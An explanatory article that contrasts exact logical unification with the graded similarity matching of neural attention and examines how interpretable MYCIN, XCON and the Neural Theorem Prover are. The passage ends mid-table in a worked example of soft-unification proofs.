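# Fuzzy and exact matching in neural networks, and what the difference means for interpretability

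## How exact matching and similarity matching work

Computer programs use matching to find out whether one item corresponds to another, such as a question to a stored fact, a rule to a situation, or a word to an earlier mention of the same thing. Logic programs use exact matching, also called crisp matching. They apply a rule only where two expressions can be made identical, so the result is either a match or no match. Neural networks use graded matching, also called fuzzy or soft matching. They represent items as lists of numbers, compute how similar two lists are, and give more similar items more influence on the result.

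The difference between exact and graded matching is relevant to interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. People can't read a network line by line as they can a small logic program. Graded matching may be one reason, but networks are also usually far larger, and their parts have no labels. A programmer writing a rule about alarms chooses the word "alarm", whereas training produces numbers that nobody has named. Telling these possible causes apart requires a precise account of both kinds of matching and of what "harder to interpret" could mean.

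### Exact matching: unification

The expressions in a logic program are terms. A constant, such as `mary` or `a`, names one particular thing. A variable, written with a capital letter in Prolog, stands for anything. A function symbol builds a larger term out of smaller ones. For example, `f(g(a), X)` has two arguments, the term `g(a)` and the variable `X`. A fact is a statement the program takes as true, and a rule is an if-then statement with one conclusion and one or more conditions. *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three rules. There is an alarm if there is a burglary, there is an alarm if there is an earthquake, and Mary calls if there is an alarm and she hears it. To determine whether Mary calls, the program finds a rule whose conclusion matches the question, turns that rule's conditions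 into new questions, and repeats this until it reaches facts.

Matching is trivial in the alarm program because its statements contain no variables. When statements do contain variables, the program has to find values for them that make two terms identical, or report that none exist. This problem is called unification, and the list of values is called a substitution. The algorithm in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (Robinson, 1965) brought unification into general use, although *Unification* (Knight, 1989) traces an earlier method to Jacques Herbrand's 1930 thesis.

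Robinson's algorithm starts with an empty substitution. It compares both terms from the left until they first differ, and takes the smaller term that begins there in each. If one of these is a variable that does not occur inside the other, the algorithm records the other as the variable's value, replaces the variable with that value everywhere, and starts the comparison again. Otherwise, it stops and reports failure. When no difference remains, the recorded substitution is the answer.

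The terms `f(g(a), X)` and `f(Y, Z)` both begin with `f`, and they first differ at `g(a)` and `Y`. Since `Y` is a variable, it takes the value `g(a)`, and the terms become `f(g(a), X)` and `f(g(a), Z)`. They next differ at `X` and `Z`. When both are variables, Robinson's algorithm replaces the alphabetically earlier one, so `X` takes the value `Z`. Both terms are now `f(g(a), Z)`, and the algorithm stops with the substitution `Y = g(a)`, `X = Z`.

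Robinson proved that this procedure always stops, because each round eliminates one variable and the terms contain only finitely many. He also proved that if any solution exists, the procedure finds the most general one, from which every other solution follows by substituting for its remaining variables. For instance, setting both `X` and `Z` to `b` also makes the two terms identical, but it is more specific than the match requires.

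Given `f(X, X)` and `f(a, b)`, the algorithm first finds the difference between `X` and `a`. It replaces both occurrences of `X` with `a`, which gives `f(a, a)` and `f(a, b)`. The next difference is between `a` and `b`, and the algorithm fails because neither is a variable. It also fails on `f(a)` and `g(a)`, because their function symbols differ, and on `X` and `f(X)`, because `X` occurs inside the term it would have to equal.

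The algorithm is exact as specified, but working systems have departed from it. Knight reported in 1989 that most systems for Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, left out the test for whether a variable occurs inside its own value, because the test is slow. He reproduces a two-line program stating that any number is less than its successor. Without the test, Prolog wrongly answers yes when asked whether some number has a successor smaller than itself.

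Another of Knight's examples uses unification to look things up. The stored facts are that Mary likes food, Mary likes wine, John likes wine and John likes Mary, and the query is for something that Mary and John both like. Prolog unifies `likes(mary, X)` with the first fact, which gives `X` the value `food`. The second half of the query then becomes `likes(john, food)`, which matches no fact. Prolog undoes the first match and tries the next fact about Mary, which gives `X` the value `wine`, and this value satisfies both halves.

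### Similarity matching: embeddings and attention

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each symbol with a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector is called the symbol's embedding, and training sets the numbers in it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In the paper's base model, each token (a word or a piece of one) had an embedding of 512 numbers.

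The usual way to compare two vectors is the dot product, which multiplies their corresponding entries and adds up the results. The dot product of (2, 1) with (2, 0) is 4, with (1, 1) it is 3, and with (−1, 2) it is 0. *Set Transformer* (2018) describes the dot product as a measure of how similar two vectors are. This is roughly right, but identical vectors don't always score highest. The dot product of (2, 1) with itself is 5, while with the longer vector (4, 2) it is 10.

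An attention head is the component of a transformer that turns such comparisons into a lookup. The head computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key and a value from the vector at each position it can attend to. The match score of a query and a key is their dot product, which Vaswani and colleagues divide by the square root of the number of entries in each vector (8 for their 64-entry vectors). Training shapes the matrices that produce queries and keys, so "similar" here means similar after a learned transformation. For example, a head can learn to match verbs with their subjects if doing so helped during training, even if the two kinds of word have little in common.

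The head then converts the scores into weights by means of softmax, a function that raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

weight of candidate *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

The attention weights are all positive and sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors.

For example, if three candidates have scores of 4, 3 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are about 54.6, 20.1 and 1, which add up to 75.7. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If the three stored values are 10, 20 and 30, the output is 12.9, which is not one of the stored values. If the second candidate is removed, the first still has a score of 4, but its weight rises to about 0.98, and the output falls to 10.4.

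The lookup is less blurred when the scores are further apart. If the scores of 4 and 3 came from dividing dot products by 8, the dot products were 32 and 24, and without the division the first candidate would have received more than 0.999 of the weight. A softmax lookup can therefore come arbitrarily close to picking a single item, and whether a given head does so depends on its trained weights.

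### From one head to a language model

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads side by side, followed by a feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately. The translation model of Vaswani and colleagues had six layers in each of its two halves, with eight heads in each attention block. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how layers pass information through the residual stream, a running total kept at each position. Each layer adds its output to this total, and later layers take their input from it. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

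Vaswani and colleagues hoped that attention "could yield more interpretable models", since one can print out the weights and see which words a head draws on. They found heads whose weights appeared to follow sentence structure. But the weights don't show what information a head copies from those words. Elhage and colleagues show that one pair of matrices determines which positions a head draws on, another pair determines what it copies from them, and the two can vary independently.

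The numbers that a network computes for a particular input are its activations. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a single unit, that researchers take to represent something, such as French text or the name of a city, though they may be wrong about what it represents. Researchers use directions because the individual coordinates of the residual stream aren't special. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers typically measure how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction, so reading a feature is also a graded match.

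### Five differences

Similarity-based unification helps to show which of the differences between softmax attention and unification, of which there are at least five, come from grading, because it is graded but works on logical terms. *Approximate Unification with Fuzzy Relations* (Turcuman, 2024) surveys the method. A table gives each pair of symbols a degree of similarity between 0 and 1, and the algorithm works much like Robinson's until it meets two different symbols. It then looks up their degree and fails if that is below a fixed cut value. Otherwise it continues, and the degree of the whole match is the lowest degree it has met. With a cut value of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.8 between `a` and `b`, the terms `f(X, X)` and `f(a, b)` match to degree 0.8, although Robinson's algorithm rejects them. Soft unification, a related neural method, computes the degrees from vectors.

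| | Unification | Similarity-based unification | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the result? | Match or no match | A degree, or no match | A weight for every candidate |
| Can it report that nothing matches? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the result for one pair depend on other candidates? | No | No | Yes |
| Does a variable have the same value wherever it occurs? | Yes | Yes | There are no variables |
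| Does consistent renaming of symbols leave the result unchanged? | Yes | Only if the degrees stay the same | Only if the vectors stay the same |

Only the first and last rows describe graded matching itself. The inability to return "no match" and the dependence on other candidates come from softmax. The loss of consistent values comes from the lack of variables, which is a separate design choice.

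A graded matcher returns a degree, but a cut value can turn any graded relation into a yes-or-no one, as Kutsia (2023) explains in *Symbolic Constraints and Quantitative Extensions of Equality*. Unlike equality, the resulting relation may not be transitive. Suppose two vectors match if their dot product is at least 0.5. Then (1, 0) matches (1, 1), and (1, 1) matches (0, 1), but (1, 0) does not match (0, 1). Such relations raise a question that never arises in exact matching. If `a` is close to `b` and to `c`, but `b` and `c` are not close to each other, is there a value for `X` that is close to both `b` and `c`? In Kutsia's account, one family of algorithms accepts `a` as the value. Another finds no solution, because it accepts only groups of symbols that are all close to one another.

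Softmax attention weights always sum to 1, even when no token matches well. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so three poor matches with scores of −4, −5 and −8 get the same weights as three good ones with scores of 4, 3 and 0. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes how trained transformers send surplus weight to the first token of the text, called an attention sink, whose value vector is close to zero, so that the head adds almost nothing. In an experiment in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), a single head had to output nothing for tokens with a flag and reproduce its input for all the others. In the solutions that used a sink, the sink's value vector was close to zero.

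The sinks appear to come from softmax rather than from graded matching in general. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on a task where a head must respond only to a trigger, any softmax head that does well must form a strong sink at the other positions. The paper's experiment then replaced softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to 1. The head performed comparably well, and its weight on the first token stayed near zero. The experiment used a model with one layer and one head on an artificial task, so it shows that a head can work without a sink when softmax is removed, but not what a large model would do. A sink is also less reliable than the failure built into unification. Unification fails whenever two terms cannot become identical, but a sink absorbs the weight only if its score exceeds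 all the others by a wide margin, which training makes likely but does not guarantee.

A candidate's weight depends on its competitors for the same reason. In the worked example, the first candidate's weight rose from 0.72 to 0.98 when another candidate was removed, and the right item likewise loses weight as similar candidates are added. The ratio between two candidates' weights stays the same whatever else is present. In exact matching, whether two terms unify depends only on those two terms, but the answer of a whole program can depend on everything in it. If Knight's database also contained the fact that John likes food, anywhere in the list, Prolog's first answer would change from wine to food.

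Knight observes that variables both hold a place for a value to come and require different parts of a term to agree. In his example, a term for a man named John uses one variable, `Y`, for both John's age and his spouse's age. This expresses the condition that John can marry only someone exactly his age. Similarity-based unification also requires this agreement, although the terms around the variable need only be similar. An attention head has nothing comparable to a shared variable. The heads in a layer run independently and add up their outputs, so if two of them have to retrieve the same item, training must have produced weights that make them do so.

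Grading itself changes what happens when symbols are renamed. Exchanging `a` and `b` throughout a logic program exchanges them in the results and changes nothing else. (If the exchanged symbols are variables, the answer may use different variable names, but it means the same.) A graded matcher attaches degrees of similarity to particular symbols, so renaming can change whether they match. If `a` is similar to `b` to degree 0.8 but to `c` only to degree 0.1, and the cut value is 0.5, replacing `b` with `c` everywhere turns a match into a failure. In a transformer, a new name brings a new embedding, and with it new match scores against everything else in the text. Experiments are needed to tell whether the change is large enough to alter the output.

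### Audit, predict, explain

Calling a system hard to interpret can mean at least three things, and a system may do well on one and badly on another.

Auditing a system means checking that it does only what it is allowed to do for a whole class of inputs. In the alarm program, for example, only one rule concludes that Mary calls, and that rule requires her to hear the alarm, so no combination of burglaries and earthquakes leads to a call unless she hears it. An auditor can check this for every such input without running the program.

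Predicting a system's behavior means saying, before it runs, what it will do on a new input. For example, one might predict that a language model will continue a text ending in "Barack" with "Obama". Graded matching still allows prediction. Given the scores, anyone with a calculator can work out in advance what the three-candidate head will return, but in a large network the scores in later layers depend on everything the earlier layers computed.

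Explaining an output means identifying, after a run, which parts of the system produced it, in a way that survives testing. For example, the claim that a certain head copied a name from an earlier sentence is supported if the model no longer produces the name without that head. Removing or replacing a component to see what changes is called an ablation. Softmax complicates ablations because removing a candidate also shifts its weight to the remaining candidates, so the ablation measures the lost contribution and the redistribution together. In the worked example, the second candidate contributed about 5.3 of the output of 12.9 (a weight of 0.27 times a value of 20), but removing it lowered the output by only 2.6.

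Exact rules do not guarantee that a system passes any of the three tests. Robinson remarked that logicians had traditionally kept each step of a deduction simple enough for a person to grasp in a single act of thought, but he deliberately dropped that requirement. His inference rule, resolution, uses unification to combine many small steps into one. He called it machine-oriented because a single application can be too much for a person to take in.

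## Expert systems: how readable exact rules were in practice

Robinson designed resolution for machines, but the builders of expert systems in the 1970s wanted rules that a specialist could read and correct. An expert system is a program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying if-then rules, which its developers get mostly from experts. Two well-known examples are MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed to advise physicians on treating infections, and R1, later known as XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure the computers it sold. Both matched exactly and used names that people had chosen for bacteria, symptoms or computer parts, so both should have been easy to audit, predict and explain if exact matching and good names were enough.

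### How a MYCIN rule fires

A physician consulting MYCIN answered a series of questions about a patient, and the program then listed suspected organisms and recommended drugs. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives the number of rules as 200 in 1975, and an editor's note adds that there were almost 500 by 1978.

MYCIN records each fact as an object, an attribute and a value. For example, the object may be `ORGANISM-1`, the attribute its gram stain (the result of a standard dye test) and the value `GRAMNEG`, for gram-negative. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives Rule 036 as a typical rule. If an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), MYCIN concludes with a strength of 0.6 that the organism is bacteroides.

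The first condition is written in LISP, the program's language, as `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`. The variable `CNTXT` stands for the organism under discussion. `SAME` looks up that organism's gram stain and tests whether `GRAMNEG` is among the recorded values. This is much simpler than unification, because `CNTXT` is the only variable and everything else is a constant, but it is just as exact. `SAME` doesn't measure similarity between values, so it treats streptococcus as no closer to staphylococcus than to any other organism.

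MYCIN works backward from a goal, like the alarm program in the previous section. To identify an organism, it retrieves all the rules that can conclude something about identity and tries them one by one. If a condition depends on a fact it does not yet have, it tries to infer that fact using other rules or asks the physician. It abandons a rule as soon as one condition fails. When a rule succeeds, MYCIN usually still tries the rest, since they may supply more evidence for the same organism or for a different one.

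MYCIN does some inexact matching when the physician types an answer. It compares the answer with the ones it expects, then looks it up in a dictionary of synonyms, and finally tries to correct the spelling. In van Melle's sample consultation, the physician types "BLOD" as the site of a culture, and the program prints "BLOOD" and continues. The inexact step produces a single symbol, which the physician can see and correct before any rule uses it.

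### Certainty factors

The experts who supplied MYCIN's rules often said that a finding "suggests" a conclusion. To represent this, MYCIN gives every recorded value a certainty factor between −1 and 1. A factor of 1 means the value is known to be correct, −1 means it is known to be wrong, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence is balanced. Each rule's conclusion also has a certainty factor, such as the 0.6 in Rule 036.

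When `SAME` finds the value it is looking for, it checks whether the value's certainty factor is greater than 0.2. If so, the condition holds and `SAME` returns the factor. Otherwise the condition fails. Shortliffe reports that the developers chose 0.2 empirically. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that without a threshold MYCIN would have pursued very weak evidence, and perhaps asked the physician more questions, to reach conclusions that could hardly affect the result.

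Suppose MYCIN has recorded that an organism is gram-negative with certainty 1, rod-shaped with certainty 0.8 and anaerobic with certainty 0.9. All three certainties exceed 0.2, so Rule 036 fires. MYCIN takes the lowest of the three, 0.8, as the certainty of the conditions as a whole and multiplies it by the rule's certainty, 0.6. It then records that the organism is bacteroides with certainty 0.48.

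Rule 050, which appears in the lecture notes *MYCIN*, also concludes that an organism is bacteroides, with a strength of 0.7. It requires that the infection is a primary bacteremia (a type of bloodstream infection), that the culture came from a normally sterile site, and that the organism probably entered through the gut. If the physician is sure of everything except the gut, and gives that a certainty of 0.6, this rule contributes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. To combine two positive factors *X* and *Y*, MYCIN uses the formula

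*Z* = *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*)

which gives 0.48 + 0.42 × 0.52, or about 0.70. Each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining distance to 1, and the order of the two rules makes no difference.

MYCIN therefore matches symbols exactly but grades its confidence in them. When it records that an organism is a rod with certainty 0.8, the recorded symbol is identical to the one in the rule, and 0.8 is MYCIN's confidence that the symbol is correct, not how closely the organism's shape resembles a rod. In similarity-based unification, a degree of 0.8 between `a` and `b` measures how alike two different symbols are. Both methods take the lowest degree among several conditions, so the arithmetic can look the same despite this difference.

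MYCIN's developers also considered grading the match itself. One of the program's questions is whether an earlier dose of a drug was "adequate", and a physician and a rule writer may understand that word differently. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes how fuzzy logic would represent both understandings and match one against the other. The developers thought this was more detail than their information could justify, so they let the physician answer "yes" with a certainty factor instead.

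### Asking why and how

During a consultation with MYCIN, a physician could type WHY to learn why the program had asked a question, or HOW to learn how it had reached a conclusion. MYCIN could answer because it recorded every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried, including the condition that had made a rule fail.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and MYCIN displays Rule 037. MYCIN has already established that the organism is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves one step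 up the chain of rules and displays Rule 003, which uses the organism's family to identify it. The physician then asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, and MYCIN cites Rule 027. When the physician asks the same question about the gram stain, MYCIN replies that the physician supplied the answer at question 11.

MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. In one of van Melle's examples, the physician asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. Rule 033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, but it applies only to cocci, which are spherical bacteria. MYCIN already had information that the organism was not a coccus, so it never tried the rule.

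Exact matching makes this kind of explanation possible. A rule that fails to match contributes nothing to the result, so an accurate explanation can either omit it or report the failed condition. In softmax attention, every candidate has some positive weight, so whoever explains the output has to decide which weights are small enough to ignore.

Auditing MYCIN was easier for a similar reason. For each attribute, the program kept a list of the rules that could change its value, so an auditor could find every rule that could conclude that an organism is bacteroides. Rule 145 excludes five drugs, including vancomycin, when the patient has meningitis. But to be sure that MYCIN never recommended vancomycin for meningitis, an auditor would also have had to read the LISP functions that chose among the drugs. Shortliffe calls the selection procedure "somewhat arbitrary" and describes it only in general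 terms, because he did not find the functions very enlightening.

MYCIN's explanations had a similar gap. Scott and colleagues note that the explanation program could read MYCIN's rules but not the code of the rule interpreter, which controlled which rules were tried and when. Programmers had written their own description of the interpreter into the explanation routines by hand. The record of which rules had fired came from the run itself, but the general account of how MYCIN chose its rules was only as accurate as that description.

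Ablations can be misleading in MYCIN too. In the worked example, removing Rule 050 lowers the certainty of bacteroides from 0.70 to 0.48, a drop of 0.22, although the rule alone would give a certainty of 0.42. The attention head in the previous section showed a similar mismatch, but MYCIN matches exactly, so its mismatch comes entirely from the formula for combining evidence.

### Small numbers and a threshold

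Certainty factors made some of MYCIN's behavior hard to predict from individual rules. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints emails from February 1976 in which the project's members argued about this. Victor Yu, who was writing the rules for meningitis, had given many of them certainty factors of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15. None of these could reach the threshold for firing other rules alone, but he intended them to add up. Bill Clancey objected that such rules were no longer independent pieces of knowledge, because changing one small factor could determine whether other rules fired.

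Under the formula, if two rules each support a conclusion with 0.1, the combined certainty is 0.19, and any condition that tests for the conclusion with `SAME` fails. Raising one of the factors to 0.12 brings the combined certainty to 0.208, and the condition holds. A person reading either rule alone therefore cannot tell whether its conclusion will have any effect.

According to a colleague's summary, Yu said he assigned the factors on a consistent scale and did not adjust them when he disliked a result. He also thought that merging the small rules into larger ones would require far more rules, to cover every combination of findings. Another member of the group, Jan Aikins, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the program's performance.

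The threshold also caused trouble when evidence conflicted. MYCIN originally computed the total support for a hypothesis and subtracted the total evidence against it. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the support to 0.999, and then a single opposing rule with a strength of 0.8 would reduce the result to 0.199, just below the threshold. This occasionally led MYCIN to wrong conclusions. In about 1977 the developers adopted a new formula by van Melle for combining a positive and a negative factor:

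*Z* = (*X* + *Y*) / (1 − the smaller of |*X*| and |*Y*|)

With this formula, the certainty in the same example stays above 0.99.

Even rewriting a rule in a logically equivalent form could change the answer. In ordinary logic, "if A or B or C, then D" means the same as three separate rules that conclude D from A, from B and from C. Suppose every rule has a strength of 0.5 and A, B and C are all certain. The single rule gives D a certainty of 0.5, while the three separate rules together give it 0.875. The developers knew about the discrepancy but never changed the program, because they saw no clear need to.

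In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper ran ten meningitis cases through MYCIN after rounding the certainty factors in its rules to coarser scales. When they allowed only multiples of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended therapy in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases, but the therapy changed in only three. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* attributes this stability to short chains of rules, to the many conclusions that rested on a single rule, and to the fact that one drug often works against several organisms. The test suggests that the exact values of the certainty factors rarely determined MYCIN's advice, but ten cases are too few to settle the matter, and the last of these reasons is specific to infectious disease.

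In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later reviewed the limitations of certainty factors and recommended belief networks instead. Belief networks also grade confidence, but they follow probability theory.

### What the rules left out

Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, came to think that reciting rules was not enough. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he argued that MYCIN's rules connect findings to diagnoses without containing the models of disease that justify the connection. In the session above, the physician learns that MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital because Rule 037 uses that information. But MYCIN cannot explain why a hospital infection should point to different bacteria, because it has no representation of the reason.

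A rule's certainty factor could also hide the reasons behind it. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a rule that suggests treating burn patients for *Pseudomonas*. Other organisms can also infect burns, but the developers gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The factor therefore combines how likely the organism is with how dangerous it would be to miss, but a reader sees only one number.

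The rules also encoded strategy without stating it. Shortliffe explains that rule writers generally put the conditions that occurred in the most rules first, so that MYCIN could discard unsuitable rules early. Rule 040 concludes that an organism is *Pseudomonas* if the culture came from blood, the organism may be *Pseudomonas*, and the patient has a certain kind of skin lesion. The rule includes the second condition, which looks circular, because an expert had said that he would ask about the lesions only if he already suspected *Pseudomonas*. This condition makes MYCIN try the other rules about identity first, but someone reading the rule would probably mistake it for medical evidence.

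Clancey proposed explicitly stating the structure, strategy and justification behind the rules. His criticism concerns what the rule authors chose to write down, so it would apply equally to rules that matched by similarity, which could omit the same things.

### XCON: exact rules in large numbers

R1 began as a research project by John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. It took a customer's order for a Digital Equipment Corporation computer, checked for missing parts, and worked out how to arrange the components. McDermott (1982) emphasizes that R1 relied mainly on matching. At each step, the rules' conditions were enough to determine what to do next, so the program seldom had to search through alternatives or undo a decision.

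When several rules matched at once, R1's rule language chose among them by general preferences, such as favoring rules with more specific conditions. A new rule could therefore take precedence over an old one that nobody had edited. As in Knight's database of likes and dislikes, each match was independent of the rest of the program, but the program's behavior depended on how the rules interacted.

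*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that Digital's XCON had reached 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. The program still performed well, but it was getting harder to modify, so Digital rewrote it in a new rule language, RIME. RIME required developers to state explicitly each rule's job in the configuration process, such as proposing an action or ruling one out. Clancey had recommended something close to this for MYCIN, but Digital's reason was maintenance rather than explanation.

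XCON's rules matched exactly and referred to things that engineers had named. The system's difficulties came from how many rules it had, how often they changed and how they interacted.

### The argument from labels

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth (2022) denies an assumption behind the examples so far, that exact rules are at least easier to read than a neural network. He considers a small causal model in which the season influences both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The model looks easy to understand, but its mathematics does not depend on the words. The same structure could describe how the season, bedroom temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep and their productivity the next day. If random strings replace the words, the model works exactly as before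 but no longer looks easy to understand.

Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting what is inside a model to things in the world. A node labeled "tree" may not respond reliably to trees, and he argues that checking whether it does is no easier than checking whether a neuron does. He even thinks networks have an advantage, because without labels it is at least obvious that we don't know what their parts represent.

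Drew McDermott (not John McDermott, who wrote R1) had made a similar complaint in 1976, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He warned that researchers who call a procedure `UNDERSTAND` may come to believe that it understands something. He suggested that they call it `G0034` instead and see whether they could still convince themselves or anyone else that it understands.

MYCIN supports part of this argument. Each of its attributes has an English text that the program uses to display rules. If a programmer had accidentally swapped the texts of two attributes, MYCIN would have drawn the same conclusions from the same data, but its explanations would have been false. The trouble with "adequate" doses is also a problem of labels, because the physician and the rule writer could have meant different things by the word.

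However, MYCIN would still be partly readable without its labels. If random strings replaced every name in Rule 036, a reader could still see that the conclusion requires three conditions, find every other rule with the same conclusion, and calculate the result for any set of inputs by hand. The reader could not tell whether the rule was medically sound. Labels are therefore essential for checking a system's rules against the world, which is all that Wentworth's definition covers, but much less important for tracing how the system reached an output.

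Physicians also connected MYCIN's labels to the facts they described, at least for the program's inputs. In each consultation, a physician read a written question about a gram stain and looked up the laboratory result to answer it. A trained network's features have no such connection, so researchers have to propose a label for each feature after training and then test it.

The argument from labels has little to do with whether matching is exact or graded. Wentworth's thought experiment works neatly because consistently renaming an exact system's symbols doesn't change its results. But his criticism would not apply to a graded system if all its parts had well-tested labels, and it would still apply to an exact system that used random strings as names.

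### The argument from size

One commenter on Wentworth's post accepts his point about labels but calls the title too strong. In the commenter's example, a probabilistic program that needs 5 unlabeled parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) is easier to interpret than a deep learning model that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem. But if the program needs a trillion and the deep learning model needs a quadrillion, people can understand neither. MYCIN is near the small end of this scale, with roughly 500 rules of a few conditions each, while GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.

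Another commenter doubts that small models are available for most problems. In their view, a probabilistic model can be much smaller than a network only when its builders already understand the process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in a physics experiment, or when the data are so noisy that there is little more to learn from them.

Some writers on AI safety go further and argue that any adequate model will be large because the world is complex. A model that predicts human writing has to represent much of what people write about, whether it consists of matrices, rules or something else. Nobody could type in every fact like "tires are usually black", so the system would have to learn them. Its learning procedure might be short and readable, but so are the procedures that train today's networks, and what those networks learn is still hard to read. The argument is plausible,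 though it is a prediction about systems nobody has built.

Size alone does not determine how hard it is to find a particular part, though. An enormous program written by people could store the fact that penguins live in Antarctica in exactly one place. Changing that entry to Canada would change every answer and poem about penguins. No one could read the whole program, but someone could still locate a fact and predict the effect of changing it. In a trained network, by contrast, most units in one layer connect to all the units in the next, and the network may represent several features in overlapping directions, so it is difficult to establish that one part has no effect on another.

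When a condition in an exact rule fails, the rule has no effect on that input, and an auditor can ignore anything that depended only on that rule. With graded matching, a weak match usually still has a small influence, and many small influences can add up. MYCIN had a small version of this problem in Yu's rules with certainty factors of 0.05 and 0.1. Those rules matched exactly, but their influences still added up, so graded matching is not the only cause.

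### Rudin's case for simple models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that many practical decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, are not complicated enough to require large models. The data for such decisions come in tables with meaningful columns, and she finds that simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones on data of this kind. For example, a short list of if-then rules that uses only a person's age, sex and number of prior offenses predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts.

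Rudin also objects to explaining a complicated model with a simpler one. If the two always agreed, the complicated model would be unnecessary, and if they sometimes disagree, the explanation is wrong for some of the people it concerns. The same objection applies to describing a trained network by rules extracted from it.

Her argument depends mainly on the rule list being short and the table's columns having names before anyone trained a model. It does not refute the claim that a model of all human writing must be large, because language does not come in a few named columns. Clancey's criticism also applies to the rule list, which does not explain why age or prior offenses should predict rearrest.

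Rudin does not require exact matching. For images, which have no named columns, she recommends a type of network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To classify a bird, the network might compare its head with the heads of several known birds and display the closest ones. This matching is graded, since each comparison returns a degree of similarity, but a person can see which parts the network compared and how much each comparison counted.

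## A theorem prover that lets similar symbols match

The Neural Theorem Prover makes graded comparisons, like Rudin's bird classifier, but inside a logic program. Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, kept Prolog's rules, variables and search, but replaced its test for whether two names are identical with a measure of how close the names' vectors are. Researchers call this soft unification. Because so much of Prolog remains, the prover helps separate the effects of graded matching from those of size and missing labels.

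Rocktäschel and Riedel wanted to fill gaps in knowledge bases, which are collections of facts such as `fatherOf(abe, homer)`, where the predicate `fatherOf` names a relation. Prolog can combine several facts into a new conclusion, but it treats `grandpaOf` and `grandfatherOf` as unrelated names. ComplEx, a neural method of the time, learns a vector for each symbol and scores possible facts directly from the vectors, so it handles similar names well but doesn't chain facts together.

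### How a proof gets its score

Suppose a knowledge base contains two facts and one rule:

```
fatherOf(abe, homer)
parentOf(homer, bart)
grandfatherOf(X, Y) if fatherOf(X, Z) and parentOf(Z, Y)
```

The query is `grandpaOf(abe, bart)`. Prolog fails immediately, because nothing in the knowledge base mentions `grandpaOf`.

The Neural Theorem Prover compares the query with the rule's conclusion, position by position. If one of the two items is a variable, the prover records the other as its value, as in ordinary unification, and the score stays the same. If both are symbols, the prover gives them a match score:

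match score = exp(−distance)

The distance is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. A symbol matches itself with a score of 1, and the score falls toward 0 but never reaches it as the distance grows.

If training has placed `grandpaOf` at a distance of 0.2 from `grandfatherOf`, the two match with a score of 0.82. This match sets `X` to `abe` and `Y` to `bart`. The prover must then prove `fatherOf(abe, Z)`, which matches the first fact perfectly and sets `Z` to `homer`. The last condition becomes `parentOf(homer, bart)`, which matches the second fact perfectly. A proof's score is that of its weakest match, so this one scores 0.82.

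The prover also considers five proofs that Prolog would reject even if the query used `grandfatherOf`. Suppose the other match scores are 0.61 for `fatherOf` and `parentOf`, 0.30 for `grandpaOf` and `fatherOf`, 0.22 for `grandpaOf` and `parentOf`, 0.50 for `abe` and `homer`, 0.41 for `homer` and `bart`, and 0.33 for `abe` and `bart`.

| Proof | Weakest match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, with the first fact for the first condition and the second fact for the second | `grandpaOf` and `grandfatherOf` | 0.82 |
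| Rule, with the first fact for both conditions | `bart` and `homer` | 0.41 |
| Rule, with the second fact for both conditions | `bart` and `homer` | 0.41 |
| Rule, with the two facts the wrong way round | `bart` and `abe` | 0.33 |
| First fact alone | `grandpaOf` and `fatherOf` | 0.30 |
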